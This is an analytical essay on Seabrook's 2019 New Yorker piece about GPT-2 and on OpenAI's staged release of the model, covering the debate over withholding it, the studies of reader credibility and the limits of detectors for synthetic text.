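# John Seabrook's "The Next Word" and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

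## What did OpenAI withhold in 2019, and how did it release the rest?

John Seabrook's *The Next Word*, a feature article in The New Yorker's issue of 14 October 2019, is about computer programs that write prose. It focuses on GPT-2, a text generator that the San Francisco company OpenAI had announced in February. When the issue came out, OpenAI was still withholding the largest version for fear of misuse, a decision that had made GPT-2 famous well beyond computer science. Seabrook got to try the withheld version.

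### How GPT-2 worked

GPT-2 is a language model, a program whose only task is to predict the next word of a text. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in Gmail, does the same on a small scale. The manager in charge of it told Seabrook that after "Have a", it is much more likely to suggest "good weekend" on a Friday than on a Tuesday. To write with a language model, software adds the predicted word to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats these steps until it has whole paragraphs. Researchers call the result synthetic text.

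Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from the standard way of writing the probability of a text, as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

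Each factor is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it. GPT-2 could consider at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It computes these probabilities from its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. For practical purposes, the finished file of weights is the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

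The full model, the largest version of GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. Its training text came from the web. Bulk copies of the web contain a lot of unintelligible text, so Radford and colleagues collected only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and only if the link had earned at least three "karma", points that reflect other users' approval. They then removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, since many standard tests draw on Wikipedia. The resulting collection, which they named WebText, contained about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

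GPT-2 was not trained specifically to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it could do a little of each because it learned from web pages that contain examples of people doing these things, such as an English sentence that quotes a French phrase and then explains it. It fell well short of specialised systems on these tasks. It was better at predicting text, and beat the previous records on seven of eight standard datasets without training on any of them. One of the seven, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that a person can complete only with at least 50 tokens of context. The full model got 63 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for the previous record and more than 95 per cent for people.

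OpenAI had also trained three smaller versions on the same text, and they scored 46, 55 and 60 per cent on LAMBADA, from smallest to largest. The four models differed only in degree, which mattered later when OpenAI had to decide how much riskier each version was than the one before it.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2, described a model that took on the style and subject of whatever opening a user typed and could stay coherent for a page or more. A good sample usually took a few tries. By OpenAI's own rough judgement, about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and The Lord of the Rings, but the post does not define "reasonable". The model could do badly on highly technical or esoteric subjects. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes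 described fires burning under water. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it chose the published samples by hand, though it thought they were not too unrepresentative.

A user with the weights could also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a second, shorter round of training on a particular kind of text. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review for a given star rating and product category. A shop could use the generated reviews to test its software, but a dishonest seller could also use them to flood a product page.

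### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the WebText dataset and the training code. The weights would have let anyone with suitable hardware run or fine-tune the full model immediately. With the dataset and the training code, another laboratory could more easily have trained a copy. OpenAI published the smallest of the four models, the code for generating text with it, and the technical paper. It also withheld the two middle-sized models, although the paper gives their designs and test results.

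Secrecy was awkward for OpenAI because of how it was founded. According to Seabrook, its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its work freely as open source unless there were safety reasons not to. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, went further and predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The February post quoted that line and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example.

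Four possible misuses stood in the post. People could use a model like GPT-2 to

- generate misleading news articles,
- impersonate others online,
- automate abusive or faked posts for social media, or
- automate spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

People were already doing all of these by hand in 2019. OpenAI worried that a program users could easily steer would make it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns at scale. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) illustrated the point on the day of the announcement with a fake news story in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile. OpenAI also listed good uses, including writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition.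 In its post, OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications". It did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", which later appeared in the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI conceded that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them. An outside group could train a comparable model from published descriptions, and the technical paper made this easier by giving the number of layers in each model and explaining how to collect the training text. Withholding could therefore only delay the spread of such a model. OpenAI claimed that the delay would mean fewer organisations could release an equivalent at first and would give the field more time to discuss the implications.

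OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing work that could be misused, like those debated for years in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that a real case would make for a better discussion. It also used the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker first and goes public once a fix exists. The analogy is loose because no single maker could fix the weakness that GPT-2 exposed, which was the readiness of people and websites to accept fluent text as human writing. The remedies OpenAI had in mind were countermeasures, technical and otherwise, and a public more sceptical of what it reads online.

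In the post, OpenAI promised only that it would "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". It gave no dates for larger versions and did not say what would have to happen before it would release the full model.

### How the release became a staged one

OpenAI released the other three versions over the following nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Score on LAMBADA | What OpenAI published with the model |
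|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 46% | Code for generating text; technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 55% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of WebText; a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
| August | 774 million | 60% | Report on the release; a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 63% | Code; a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

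The first post and the technical paper list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, figures that OpenAI later corrected.

OpenAI seems to have adopted the staged release after February, since its post that month contains neither the phrase nor the idea. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the company "revised its stance" in May, and the public record fits that account better than OpenAI's later description of a plan it had from the start. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) counts February as the first stage, and in November the company wrote of "our original staged release plan". OpenAI's staff may well have had later releases in mind in February, but they did not announce any, so people who argued about the decision that month were arguing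 about a refusal with no stated end.

Some of the discussion that OpenAI had asked for took place in between. In early March it held a dinner together with the Partnership on AI, an association to which it belongs. The guests considered whether AI researchers could make a review before open publication work in practice, as Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) relate in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*

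In May OpenAI updated its February post to introduce two mechanisms. The first, staged release, meant releasing a family of models gradually, with enough time after each release for people to assess the model, discuss what it means for society and see its effects. The second, partnership-based sharing, meant giving unreleased models to chosen research groups. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version to the public and shared the two larger ones with partners in the AI and security communities.

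Staged release and sharing the full model with partners each make up for a weakness in the other. Nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them, so it makes sense to release a less dangerous version first and watch how people use it. But a few months without misuse of a small model prove little about a large one if forgers only become interested once the text is good enough. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of such models became more reliable and coherent. Partners could look for those dangers in the full model before the public had it.

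For the May release, OpenAI judged that the 355-million model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest version and a substantially lower one than the full model. It also believed that many others could already train something of similar ability. It named seven considerations:

- how easily various kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model;
- what part humans play in producing the text;
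- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon;
- evidence of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe;
- proofs of concept, such as the generator of Amazon reviews;
- how strongly people wanted the models for beneficial purposes;
- the views of stakeholders and experts.

The human part matters because someone who can discard bad samples can still use a model that fails half the time. A propagandist would lose only a few minutes doing so, though the model would be useless to someone who wants to post its output unread. Replication differs from the other items because it affects what withholding can achieve, not how harmful the model is. If many groups can train an equivalent, holding back one copy protects little. OpenAI wrote that the state of replication had informed its choice. It set no thresholds for the seven items,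 did not rank them, and said it remained uncertain about some, so an outsider could not have used the list to predict when the next model would appear.

OpenAI also published about 250,000 text samples for each combination of model and settings, including the full model. This let researchers outside the partnerships study the full model's output and try to build detectors for it without having the model.

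When the six months ended in August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, about half the size of the full model, along with the report it had promised and a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could adapt for sharing their models. It named four partners. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to disinformation from language models, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was working on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether statistical methods could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI also gave its first rough date for the full model, which it planned to release "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version gave it reason to change course.

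No such reason came up, and OpenAI published the full model's code and weights on 5 November, twenty-two days after the date on Seabrook's issue. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had continued its staged release to give the field a test case of the whole process. It also hoped that access to the full model would help people detect GPT-2's output. OpenAI did not announce a release of the full WebText dataset in the post, though it had published part of the dataset in May.

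## What does the article report, and how does it present the decision?

Seabrook approaches the subject of GPT-2 through an e-mail he was writing to his son in Gmail. He had typed "I am p", meaning to continue with "pleased", when Smart Compose suggested "proud of you", and he pressed Tab to accept. It bothered him that the program's phrase was kinder than his own, and most of the article follows from that discomfort. He wants to know how much of writing a machine can take over and what the writer loses by it. He gives OpenAI's decision far less space. He also describes what psychologists and neuroscientists know about composition, the long rivalry in AI between hand-coded rules and machine learning, and Grammarly, a program that corrects prose and found 109 faults in the copy-edited article.

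### The visit to OpenAI

In the summer of 2019, Seabrook visited OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told him that a superintelligent machine would bring its owner so much wealth that it could "break capitalism", and that OpenAI wanted to spread the benefits widely. The company also hoped to prepare for the danger such machines would pose if nobody had taught them to "love humanity".

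Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had claimed in a lecture that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. When Seabrook asked about this, Sutskever softened the claim slightly. He said he had used the word informally, but that a system that predicted well enough "ought to understand". These conversations help to explain why OpenAI took such trouble over a program that made mistakes like describing fires burning under water. Its leaders saw GPT-2 as an early step towards something much more powerful.

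Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, gave the reason for withholding the full model. Until then, he said, any piece of writing "was like a certificate that a human was involved in it", and now it no longer was. His argument is broader than the list of misuses OpenAI published in February, because it doesn't depend on any particular misuse. People take a well-formed letter or review as a sign that somebody took the trouble to write it, and they lose that sign once a machine can produce the same thing for almost nothing.

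This is a weaker reason for withholding a model than it sounds. Fluent writing had never been a fully reliable certificate of human authorship. Seabrook reports that Les Perelman of MIT and his students had built a bot whose nonsense essays could win excellent scores from a grading program, and that software at the Washington Post was writing up high-school football games. The certificate also loses its value once any fluent model is public, whoever published it. Amodei spoke of it as already gone, and by the time the issue appeared anyone could download a GPT-2 half the size of the full one. Withholding the full model could give people at most a few more months to get used to doubting what they read. Seabrook doesn't raise these objections in the article, and goes straight back to the e-mail to his son.

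### The experiment with the magazine's archive

Seabrook then asked whether GPT-2 could write for The New Yorker, a question he admits was self-centred. Brockman offered to fine-tune the full model on the magazine's archive and promised to use the archive for nothing else. The training text was all the non-fiction published since 2007, plus some digitised classics going back to the 1960s. A person reading day and night would need almost two weeks to finish it. Jeff Wu, who oversaw the work, said the model had processed it in under an hour.

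Amodei gave the demonstration on a laptop. The user pasted in an opening, clicked a button and got a continuation. Sliders controlled how long and how adventurous the text was, and one of them set the "nucleus sampling". This method keeps the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and draws one of them at random. The same opening can therefore produce a different text at every click.

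The first opening came from Lillian Ross's 1950 Profile of Ernest Hemingway, which begins on his farm outside Havana. GPT-2's continuation had a plump dog, a "tiny cow of the same name" and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. In the next passage Hemingway wore an overcoat "with the body of a ship" and three chain-link belts, and cigarettes had burned his hands so badly that he had to have his face covered.

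AI researchers call such errors world-modelling failures. Seabrook missed them on first reading because the cadence was so familiar that he assumed the writer was competent and didn't notice the gravy. This is relevant to concerns about misuse, since people skimming a news feed read less carefully than a staff writer testing a machine. He was also struck that GPT-2's text mentioned a belt, eyeglasses, cigarettes and Italy, which all come up later in Ross's piece, though GPT-2 had not trained on it. This proves little, because a long Profile mentions hundreds of things and he lists only the matches.

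The text drifted with each click, and after three or four it had little to do with the opening. When Seabrook had GPT-2 write less at a time, it stayed on the subject a little longer before turning into gibberish. He also tried the openings of John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. After an hour, his excitement had given way to "queasiness".

OpenAI then let Seabrook log in remotely. On the flight home he pasted in notes from his interviews, and GPT-2 made up quotations from Sutskever in the same window as the real ones. They sounded enough like Sutskever that Seabrook worried he would print one by mistake.

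Seabrook sent a sample of the model's prose to the Harvard psycholinguist Steven Pinker, who called it "superficially plausible gobbledygook". Pinker explained that people who speak or write start from a meaning and an intention and turn them into words. Seabrook fed part of this reply to GPT-2, let the model continue it, and asked people to mark where Pinker stopped. Almost everyone failed this "Pinker Test", including Amodei and Perelman. Only David Ferrucci, who had led the research on IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, passed.

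A close reader can spot the machine's part because it contradicts itself. It faults Pinker's view for assuming that meaning and intent belong together, then calls their separation an illusion, citing a learning scientist who does not exist. The passage therefore supports Pinker's complaint about coherence, even though it fooled nearly everybody. The test was also narrow. Seabrook used a single passage and does not report how many people he asked, and finding where human and machine text meet within a paragraph is harder than telling a whole machine-written article from a human one.

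Online readers could click a link at the end of each section to see what the fine-tuned model had predicted would come next. In a note on method, the magazine disclosed that it had generated more than one response each time and selected the one it printed.

### Delay, danger and the missing critics

In Seabrook's account, OpenAI announced in February that the full release "would be delayed, because the machine was too good at writing". OpenAI actually wrote "we are not releasing the trained model", and cited concern about malicious use. "Delayed" fairly describes what the company was doing by October, after it had adopted the staged release. Using the word for the February decision makes a refusal look like a postponement, and makes the people who objected to it look unreasonable. "Too good at writing" also changes the reason, because how well a model writes doesn't determine how much harm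 people can do with it.

Seabrook gives the critics one sentence, without naming them or describing their arguments. He writes that the announcement struck them as "a grandiose publicity stunt", but that it was in keeping with OpenAI's mission of advancing AI while preparing for its dangers. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a decision can fit a company's mission and also win it publicity.

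He gives the dangers a full paragraph. Dishonest sellers could flood Amazon or Yelp with fake reviews. Russian troll farms could automate their posts about Brexit, and stock manipulators could publish false analyst reports that set off automated selling. An imitation of the dead jihadi preacher Anwar al-Awlaki could go on producing tracts. Seabrook offers no case, expert or estimate to support any of this, and each scheme needs more than fluent text. The stock fraud, for instance, works only if the schemer gets the false reports published where trading programs will pick them up, and the programs then act on them.

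Later in the article, Seabrook imagines a different danger, "a burst water main of babble" that floods the internet and drowns out human voices, after which the machines train on their own meaningless prose. Easily generated text could cause this without any propagandists or fraudsters, and keeping one model out of the wrong hands would not prevent it once ordinary companies and users had models of their own. Seabrook does not connect this danger with the decision to withhold GPT-2.

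Seabrook also claims that the full version was particularly dangerous because it could be fine-tuned. But users could fine-tune the smaller versions too, and OpenAI had made all three public. The experiments in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) date from July, when only the two smallest versions were public. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews and concluded that anyone could efficiently generate large numbers of fake reviews with a desired sentiment this way. Fine-tuned GPT-2 kept the sentiment of the original review more reliably than GPT-2 without fine-tuning, although another method did better on each set of reviews.

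The full model wrote more coherent prose than the smaller versions, which matters more for a long analyst's report than for a three-line product review. The magazine's own experiment supports his worry better than his scenarios do, because it showed how quickly OpenAI's staff could get a general model to imitate one publication.

The outside experts Seabrook quotes doubt that GPT-2 understands anything. Kris Hammond, a co-founder of the company Narrative Science, called it "a card trick". Ferrucci did not expect machine learning alone to achieve understanding and was betting on hybrids of pattern recognition and coded knowledge. Seabrook quotes nobody from outside OpenAI on whether it should have withheld the model. Doubts about GPT-2's understanding do not settle that question, because gobbledygook may be harmless but may also do harm if people believe it.

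By October 2019 a reader who wanted to judge the decision could have used several other facts that are missing from the article:

- OpenAI had admitted that others could reproduce GPT-2, had shared the full model with research partners and planned to publish it within months;
- other groups had published models just as large, among them the one in *CTRL* (2019), a September paper from the software company Salesforce, which at 1.63 billion parameters was the largest public language model to date;
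- academic language researchers had reacted to the February decision largely with hostility, as Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the day after the announcement.

OpenAI's decision kept the full model from most researchers, yet the company fine-tuned it for Seabrook's magazine and let him try it on a plane. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because it could give him remote access without handing over the weights. He could not copy or alter the model, and the company could cut him off. But the same arrangement would have let sceptical researchers test the full model, and the article does not explain why OpenAI did not offer it to them.

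Seabrook otherwise serves his readers well. He explains next-word prediction without jargon, prints the model's blunders along with its successes, and marks off machine-written text from his own. He also covers OpenAI's funding. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit but became a limited partnership in March 2019 to attract investors, and in July Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment as part of an "exclusive computing partnership". A spokesperson told him that this gave Microsoft no control over the AI that OpenAI creates. Brockman had promised that the benefits would reach everyone, but Seabrook writes that how they would do so "remains to be seen". He also remarks that the safest course might be to stop trying to build a machine as intelligent as people, and that this was not part of OpenAI's business plan.

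### Liberman's objection

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, answered the article within days on the blog Language Log, in a post that New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019) quotes at length. He objected to "evaluation by demonstration", which AI researchers had learned to distrust decades earlier. People read too much into what a machine does, and anyone who wants to show how good it is will keep the successes and discard the failures. Liberman wrote that he would be surprised if Seabrook had not done a bit of this with the predicted texts. The magazine's note on method confirms that some responses were discarded, but does not give the number.

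Language Log's *Mrs. Transformer-XL Tittlemouse*, a post from that December, discusses a sample from another language model, Transformer-XL, whose developers generated it at random rather than hand-picking it. The sample is an encyclopedia entry on a Beatrix Potter story, which it says was partly inspired by the author's "two nieces, Petunia and Petunia". The post describes such models as imitating some patterns of language "almost perfectly, while managing to miss common sense almost entirely".

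Liberman recommended the Winograd Schema Challenge as a proper test. In each problem, the reader must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Each pronoun has two possible referents, so guessing gives 50 per cent. OpenAI had reported 70.7 per cent for the full GPT-2, against a previous record of 63.7 and more than 92 for people. *Evaluating linguistic novelty in text generation using RAVEN* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) later analysed GPT-2's text systematically and found that its grammar was usually sound while its meaning often went wrong. Seabrook had formed much the same impression, though from too few samples to establish it.

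Liberman also suspected that malicious fakes would routinely contain world-modelling failures, which he thought undermined OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model. This part of his case is less convincing, because a forger can discard bad samples, as the magazine did, and even a careful reader misses some of the bad ones.

### How the verdict on machine prose has aged

Seabrook concluded that GPT-2 could not have written his article because a long narrative, structured to advance a story, was "at least for now" completely beyond it. He was right about GPT-2, but his explanation now looks wrong. He thought that deep learning could not reason because it lacked a coded base of procedural knowledge. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon note in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) that generative AI had reached a rating of 2700 on Codeforces, a demanding site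 for programming contests, by 2025. Developers achieved this mainly by training larger neural networks for longer, with little of the hand-coded knowledge he had thought necessary.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' main experiment resembles the magazine's but adds the controls that Liberman had found lacking. Writers with a master of fine arts (MFA), the standard American degree in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages in pairs, without knowing which was which.

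The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the machine's passage, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human's.

| Readers | What they judged | Model with instructions only | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA-trained | Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General | Closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
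| General | Quality of the writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Trained readers strongly preferred human writing to passages from models given only instructions. After fine-tuning, the researchers estimate, those readers would choose the machine's passage 74 per cent of the time for style and 58 per cent for quality. Fine-tuning removed much of what had made the machine's writing recognisable, such as its density of clichés. A leading detection program recognised 97 per cent of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. Amodei's certificate had become very hard to check, at least for short literary prose. It was also cheap to forge, since fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of 81 dollars.

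The most impressive result is that trained readers preferred the machine's writing for quality, though this was the narrowest margin in the fine-tuned column. General readers preferred the machine more strongly but hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. The study also did not test long narratives, which GPT-2 had been unable to manage. Chakrabarty and colleagues judged that the models of the time could not yet keep a long narrative coherent without help, but expected that they soon would. People were already assembling whole books from shorter machine-written passages.

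The New Yorker has since returned to the subject in Vauhini Vara's essay "What If Readers Like AI-Generated Fiction?" Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* summarises one of the tests she describes, in which Chakrabarty showed creative-writing graduate students AI imitations of Junot Díaz, Sigrid Nunez and Tony Tulathimutte. The students preferred the imitations or could not tell the difference. That test compared AI imitations with the writers' own prose, whereas the larger study compared them with imitations by other people.

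## Was withholding the model justified on what was known in 2019?

Most people in the 2019 dispute accepted that a program able to write fluent text could be misused, and most expected other laboratories to have an equivalent within months. They disagreed about how much a delay of a few months would help and who should decide. Given what OpenAI knew in February, a short delay was defensible, but the open-ended refusal it announced was much harder to defend. Some critics would have accepted a delay with a fixed end date. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who opposed the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), said that if OpenAI really thought GPT-2 so dangerous, it should commit to publishing the model on a specific day in the near future.

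### The objections

The crudest charge was that OpenAI wanted publicity. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that they had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. The Next Web considered the embargo normal practice, but blamed OpenAI for mixing, in one e-mail, a story about a particular model with one about the ethics of releasing models in general. OpenAI replied that it had meant only that it wasn't sure GPT-2 was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous.

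Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on his blog that he suspected OpenAI was sincerely worried and also liked attention. Later interviews partly support this. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI under the name Cameron. People had told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also called withholding it "a symbolic thing" and said that OpenAI wanted to speak first because Google researchers had just named long, realistic articles as a possible use of a similar model. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly avoid being accused of seeking attention, because warning that its model is newly dangerous also implies that the model is newly capable, and other researchers take this as a bid for credit.

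A more serious complaint was that OpenAI had broken the norm of open publication and shut out academics. Google had published its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, feared that commercial laboratories, which already had reasons to keep code and data to themselves, would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, told a panel that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the least computing power and do little to stop malicious people from copying the work.

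OpenAI's four partnerships only partly met this complaint, because others who asked for access got less than they needed. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration version of one of the smaller models, without the weights or any way to change how the program selected words. A forger could change the word selection to make the text harder to detect, so the group could not study the problem it cared about.

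The EFF also objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything like a rigorous assessment, though it took no position on whether withholding the model was right. The criticism was accurate. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague had alarmed him in April by pointing out that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions about release. On the panel, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two OpenAI researchers, defended the decision on different grounds. They said they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that people would do more good than harm with the model.

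This disagreement is about the burden of proof. The EFF expected anyone who departs from open publication to show that the danger is real. Askell and Brundage wanted some confidence that the model was safe before OpenAI published it. Their position is reasonable for a few months, while somebody does the missing research, but it would have been a poor reason to withhold the model indefinitely, because nobody can ever rule out harm from a general tool.

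The best objection to withholding the model was that the most dangerous people could build it themselves. Lipton called GPT-2 good but ordinary research, of a kind he would have expected within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. Howard estimated that training it in a month on 80 rented graphics processors would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone in less of a hurry could buy eight processors and do it in ten months for about $20,000. A government that wanted to swing a foreign election, which was the misuse he thought most likely, could easily afford either. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), conceded that some of those with the most to gain from the model could replicate it.

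Zhang went further and argued that publication would make people safer. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. A deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, but it did little damage because everyone had heard of it.

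Zelikman thought the comparison failed because people mostly use pictures to back up what they tell each other in words. If they had to doubt the words as well, they would need to verify the identity of everyone they talked to online, or trust only a small circle. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Fake comments in favour of ending America's net-neutrality rules had been easy to spot because nearly all followed the same format, but a language model could word each one differently.

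Zhang's argument is also a better case for publicity than for publishing the weights. Many people learned from the February headlines that machines could write plausible news, and nobody needed the full model for that. Zhang's partial answer was that the public meets new technology through the websites and artworks that people build with open models. But hobbyists could build these with the smaller versions too, and in May the programmer Adam King put up a website where anyone could try those versions.

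### The case for waiting

Even if withholding the model could not stop a government, it might slow down everyone else. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* divides possible misusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI expected the staged release to affect mainly the first two. A troll who could run a downloaded model in an afternoon would not spend $50,000 and several months building one.

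Howard valued the delay because it gave people time to prepare. He was reluctant to accept the AI equivalent of a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a security flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. He wrote that people had warned about language models before, but that hardly anyone prepares for a danger until they see it. Still, his post only weakly supports OpenAI's decision. Most of it sets out the case for release, including the point that the public would need the same tools to fight back, and he ended by saying that he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

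Zelikman argued that researchers should work out their rules on a case where little is at stake. Cameron gave Shevlane much the same reason. He said progress was so fast that norms that looked like a joke in 2019 would be very important within five years, and by then it would be too late to start. This is a good reason to rehearse, but rehearsing on a fairly harmless model is risky, because people who decide that the first warning was a false alarm may ignore the next one. Lipton thought the damage was already done. He wanted a serious public discussion of the risks and considered a press campaign the wrong way to start one.

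Withholding the model also kept OpenAI's options open, because it could not undo a release. So even a modest chance of serious harm can justify waiting, provided that waiting has few drawbacks and someone uses the time to learn more. Whether OpenAI's decision was justified depends a good deal on what it did with the nine months.

### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

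Picking the best samples makes the models hard to compare, since even a weak model sometimes produces something convincing. Kreps and McCain therefore used no human editor in their next study. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a Times report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and used a program to remove advertisements and other stray text. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

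The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first increase was 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, which was too small to be statistically significant with so few readers. OpenAI said the small second increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Anyone could already download the 774-million model, so publishing the full model would add only whatever extra risk it posed.

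That reasoning is sound for a single step, but a laboratory that always compares a new model with its last release can end up far from where it began after many small steps. A forger also cares less about the average story than about the best ones. In *Release Strategies*, Kreps and McCain report that 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model. They also tested only one news event, so the scores are weak evidence about product reviews or social-media posts.

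In their comments, many readers said they could not follow the logic of their story, and some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written it. Even readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. One reader, however, objected that a story from the 355-million-parameter model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

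OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce text consistent with particular extremist ideologies.

The detector that OpenAI released with the full model identified the model's output with about 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI had written in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to reach between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. Most posts on any website come from people, so even a low error rate can flag more human posts than synthetic ones. If a site received a million posts and 10,000 were synthetic, a detector that was 95 per cent accurate on both kinds would correctly flag 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

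| | 95% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts caught, out of 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged, out of 990,000 | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flagged posts that are synthetic | 16% | 91% |

With the 95 per cent detector, about five out of every six people whose posts the site removed would be innocent. The detector would do worse in real conditions because, according to *Release Strategies*, accuracy passed 90 per cent only for texts of about 70 words or more, and most social-media posts are shorter. Fine-tuning also makes detection harder. The accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76 per cent on the output of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

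Detectors can still help investigators. The Middlebury group tried one that missed most of the text from fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to look more closely at the network, though not to delete any one post. OpenAI also wanted platforms to look at other signs, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

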